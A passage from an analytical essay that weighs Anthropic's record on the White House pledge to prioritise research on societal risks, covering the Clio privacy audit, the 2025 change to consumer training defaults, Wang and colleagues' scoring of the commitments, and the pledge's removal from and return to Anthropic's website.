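The pledge covers both research on privacy and privacy in practice, and Anthropic's record is better on the research.

Clio is also privacy research, since its purpose is to learn about many people without exposing any one of them. Before releasing the data from the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to use it to identify a user or learn something private about a person, a small group or an organization. They failed, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic responded that it would substantially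 raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies.

The audit covered only the data that Anthropic releases to outsiders. Anthropic's description of the threats it was guarding against explicitly excludes its internal use of Clio and its handling of user data in general.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced less protective terms for consumers' data. Previously, it did not train its models on consumers' chats by default. Under the new terms, it does so unless the user opts out, and it may keep the chats of users who don't opt out for up to five years. The company said the data would make future models better at skills such as coding and reasoning, and would help it catch harmful use without flagging harmless conversations. The change did not affect business customers.

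These benefits are real, and the pledge also asks for safer models. But the default matters a great deal, because many people never change a setting. Anthropic has described the default inconsistently. Its July 2026 account of its commitments said that customers can "opt-out" of training. A month later, its appendix on the pilot described the Claude Code users in METR's sample as people who had "opted in".

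The appendix mentions that condition only for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A Clio study may therefore still include ordinary chats from people who have opted out of training, although no researcher would read them. Anthropic may share answers from the AI interviews with outside researchers or journalists, in line with each participant's choice about sharing.

Anthropic has also refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 it sued the US government, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic alleges that the label was illegal punishment for its "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue were at risk, as Field reported. Its refusal on surveillance protects people's privacy more directly than a research paper does, including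 the privacy of people who have never used Claude.

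## How outsiders have judged Anthropic's record

Wang and colleagues wrote the most detailed outside review of the White House commitments. It is mostly favorable to Anthropic, which ranked second of 16 companies, but Anthropic received only half the available points on the seventh commitment.

### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the White House text. They applied these to the seven original companies, the eight that signed in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Two of the four authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. All four then discussed the cases where the two disagreed.

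The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. A zero could therefore mean that the company did nothing, that it did something without publishing proof, or that the researchers missed the right document.

OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0% and Google 76.7%. The average was 53.3% in the text of both the longer preprint and the published conference version. It appears as 53% in the preprint's abstract and 54% in the conference version's abstract.

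Anthropic's score of 80% is 24 points out of 30. Four of those points, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, were automatic because Anthropic had no models that produced either. Leaving them out would lower the score only slightly, to 20 out of 26, or 77%.

Anthropic earned 22 of the 23 points on the first six commitments but only 2 of the 7 on the last two, which cover societal risks and the use of AI for society's biggest problems.

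### Two points out of four

The table compares Anthropic's results on the seventh commitment with those of three other companies, as Wang and colleagues report them in the preprint.

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Amazon | Apple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empower trust and safety teams | No | No | No | No |
| Advance AI safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advance privacy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
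| Protect children | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score on all 30 indicators | 80.0% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 13.3% |

On this commitment, Anthropic did no better than Apple, which came last overall.

Anthropic earned the point for safety research with its work on supervising advanced models, understanding their inner workings and training them on how they reach an answer. It earned the point for protecting children because it reports child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such reports.

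To earn the point on trust and safety, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that it had enough resources and authority to deal with risks "such as bias and misinformation". This is the only part of the seventh commitment's scoring that covers bias. Google and Inflection earned the point because they had built trust and safety checks into their launch preparations and let those teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. For Anthropic, the researchers found a company-wide goal of speeding up safety work but nothing about empowering a trust and safety team.

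A new review might raise that zero. In its July 2026 account, Anthropic describes a Safeguards team that tests models with outside experts. Both this team and the staff who fine-tune the models receive the results of red-teaming. The company can also restrict or remove accounts that break its rules. But it gives no budget or headcount for the team, so an outsider still couldn't tell whether the resources are sufficient.

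The zero for privacy looks too harsh even for 2024. The researchers gave it because they found no relevant evidence, but their test was whether a company had tried to reduce privacy risks from a model's output or from stored user data. By then Anthropic had described Clio, its tool for studying conversations without reading them, and it did not yet train on consumers' chats by default. Amazon got the point for publishing research on subjects such as private text generation, so Anthropic arguably deserved it too.

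Anthropic would not necessarily lose that point today for later changing its training default. Wang and colleagues credited companies for steps in the right direction even when their other conduct contradicted those steps. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, while noting that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

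None of the four indicators covers research on discrimination, which is the biggest problem with using this score to judge the pledge. When the researchers scored Adobe, they said they did not count its research on AI fairness as AI safety research. By the same rule, Anthropic's December 2023 study would have earned it nothing on the seventh commitment.

Outside reviewers credited Anthropic for testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet for discrimination and stereotypes, but counted this under the sixth commitment, on public reporting. They considered Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public helped write rules for a chatbot, only under the eighth commitment, and rejected it there because it didn't teach citizens about AI.

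If Wang and colleagues had added a fifth indicator for research on bias, Anthropic would almost certainly have passed it and scored three out of five, or four with the privacy point. The official score is therefore a fair guide to what Anthropic had documented on the four existing indicators, but it doesn't adequately measure the company's research on societal risks.

The scoring also supports the view that the pledge is too vague to be kept or broken. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, and the researchers name ambiguous wording as a core reason. To score the seventh commitment, they had to write standards that are not in the White House text. They set these standards at what they considered the minimum for public accountability, and still doubted whether commitments this general mean much.

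### Reviews that relied on the companies' own accounts

In July 2024, a year after the announcement, Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. Anthropic and five others answered, and Inflection did not. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Heikkilä found evidence that companies had invested in safety research and technical measures such as red-teaming, but less evidence of progress on information sharing and public reporting. Brief answers to a journalist are weak evidence that a company kept a promise, because the company picks the examples.

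Transformer's report from the same summer contains little about societal risks. Its examples of poor compliance concern rewards for finding flaws, rushed testing and a lack of tests for whether a model can copy itself. Anthropic isn't among the companies it criticizes.

Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer that the companies had put together "the trappings of really responsible AI development and use" without much follow-through. He also complained that outsiders don't learn what companies test for in red-teaming or what they find. This complaint applies less to Anthropic's work on discrimination, since the company published the prompts, the data and some unflattering results.

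The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, began a third attempt in December 2024, asking signatories for a written statement on their progress, broken down by commitment if possible. It has released the replies in a file that opens with an email from Amazon's Ellen Schrantz (2025).

Schrantz listed fairness and privacy among Amazon's principles for responsible AI but mentioned no research on discrimination. Google and Inflection specifically addressed the seventh commitment. The replies are in alphabetical order, and none from Anthropic appears between those from Amazon and the chip designer Arm. This absence matters little because Anthropic already had a public web page about its voluntary commitments.

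### The pledge disappears from Anthropic's website

That web page is the only part of Anthropic's conduct that Wang and colleagues singled out for praise. They recommended it as a model for other companies because they said Anthropic listed every commitment it had made and matched them to what it had done. They added that this did not show whether Anthropic met their standards or the White House's.

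In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. These included the promise to research bias and discrimination, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. Anthropic had not announced a change of policy. After the removal drew attention, Jack Clark said that nothing had changed in substance.

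The pledge was back on Anthropic's list by 28 August 2025.

It is hard to say exactly what the page looked like before the removal. Anthropic has an archived copy dated 19 November 2024 that also lists the pledge. But it mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, so someone must have edited the text after the stated date. The copy could come from shortly before the removal or from after the pledge's return.

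It is also unclear whether the pledge is still on the list. The page, which Anthropic last updated on 23 July 2026, names the related commitments after each group of activities, and the July 2023 pledge is not among them. This does not show whether the pledge is still on the list, because two older copies of the page also left it out of those lines but included it on the list.

Wang and colleagues' praise seems too generous for this pledge. Anthropic listed it as the seventh commitment but, in these copies, never linked it to a specific activity, so readers could not tell from them what the company had done to meet it.

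The removal is weak evidence that Anthropic broke the pledge, since its research continued and the pledge reappeared within months. But it does show how little held the company to its word, because Anthropic could drop a promise to the US government from its public record without explanation. The change came to light only because a watchdog group noticed it.

### Discrimination or safety in general

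Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's record is about whether to judge it by the seventh commitment's title or, as Wang and colleagues did, by the sentence stating what companies agreed to do.

The companies also disagree about what the seventh commitment covers. In its reply to the Brennan Center, Google listed some work on social and ethical risks under it, along with tests for deception and hacking, a framework for severe risks from future models, and its approach to biosecurity. Inflection wrote almost entirely about reducing bias, for example by collecting more representative data and checking its models on uses that involve marginalized groups.

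Anthropic has research to show on either reading of the pledge, including a great deal of safety research, the December 2023 study and other work on bias. The broad reading is riskier for Anthropic because it also covers privacy and the trust and safety team, where outsiders found the record thinner.

Still, the word "discrimination" is in the promise's title, so it is hard to defend a reading that lets a company ignore discrimination altogether.

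### Research that would have happened anyway

Anthropic would probably have done the December 2023 study without the pledge, because its researchers were already working on bias.

Outside reviewers have not tried to separate work done after the pledge from work done before it. When Wang and colleagues searched for evidence, they asked what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for work it had finished before signing.

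The paper found that the original seven signatories scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. It suggests that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores mostly reflect how the companies already operated, and the pledge may have had little effect.

Those who think Anthropic kept its promise can reply that the companies agreed to "prioritize" research, not to start it, so a company could keep the promise by continuing good work it had already begun. The wording seems to support this reading, but it also means that Anthropic's work from 2023 is poor evidence that the pledge achieved anything.

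It is also unclear whether Anthropic has continued its research on discrimination. In August 2025, Anthropic said that it "conducts research on" discriminatory model outputs, but those words linked to the December 2023 study.

### What "prioritize" should cost

A priority normally gets money, people or computing power ahead of something else. None of these reviews measured how much of these went to research on societal risks. Wang and colleagues come closest by requiring that a trust and safety team have sufficient resources, but that requirement concerns enforcement staff, not researchers.

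Sceptics can point out that the Societal Impacts team is small compared with the rest of Anthropic, but Anthropic can reply that it is large compared with similar teams at its main competitors.

Anthropic publishes amounts for some of its other public-interest work. In July 2026, it reported a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation and an initial $150 million for Claude Corps, a programme that places early-career fellows with nonprofits. Both fit the eighth commitment better than the seventh. They suggest that Anthropic is willing to publish a figure when it wants to show that something matters, so the lack of one for research on discrimination is at least weak evidence about the priority it gives that work.

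The pledge sets no threshold, so anyone who claims that Anthropic succeeded or failed on this point has to supply their own.

### Papers and products

Inflection and Google quoted different versions of the seventh commitment when they wrote to the Brennan Center. Google used the title from the official list, which asks for research. Inflection used the fact sheet's wording, which includes a promise to release AI that mitigates the dangers, and described how user complaints could lead it to retrain a model. So at least one signatory accepted in writing that the commitment covers products.

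Anthropic's record is much stronger on papers than on products. Wang and colleagues would accept published work as enough to meet the one indicator about research.

The evidence on Anthropic's products is mixed. Anthropic changed Claude's constitution after consulting the public and tests new models for stereotypes, but Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring decisions even with anti-bias prompts.

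Without discrimination scores for Anthropic's newer models, outsiders can confirm that it did research but not that its products became fairer as a result.

### Claude 2.0 and the pledge's scope

A more technical objection is that the 2023 study, Anthropic's best evidence, doesn't count toward the pledge because it tested Claude 2.0. Wang and colleagues say the July commitments as a whole applied only to models beyond the industry frontier of the time, which would exclude Claude 2.0.

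This objection is weak, because the seventh commitment mentions no particular models. The companies also agreed to begin immediately. If the commitment covered only models more powerful than the July 2023 frontier, a company that wanted to start studying discrimination the next day would have had no public model to study.

Wang and colleagues did not apply the limit strictly either. For indicators about a specific model, they looked at each company's flagship at the end of 2024, which for Anthropic was an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The indicators for the seventh commitment are about a company's general conduct.

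The study measured discrimination in Claude 2.0, which Anthropic has since replaced many times, so its 2023 scores can't show how the company's current models treat people. It is good evidence of what Anthropic did in the first months after the pledge, but it becomes weaker evidence of a continuing priority with every new Claude that the company releases without repeating the test.
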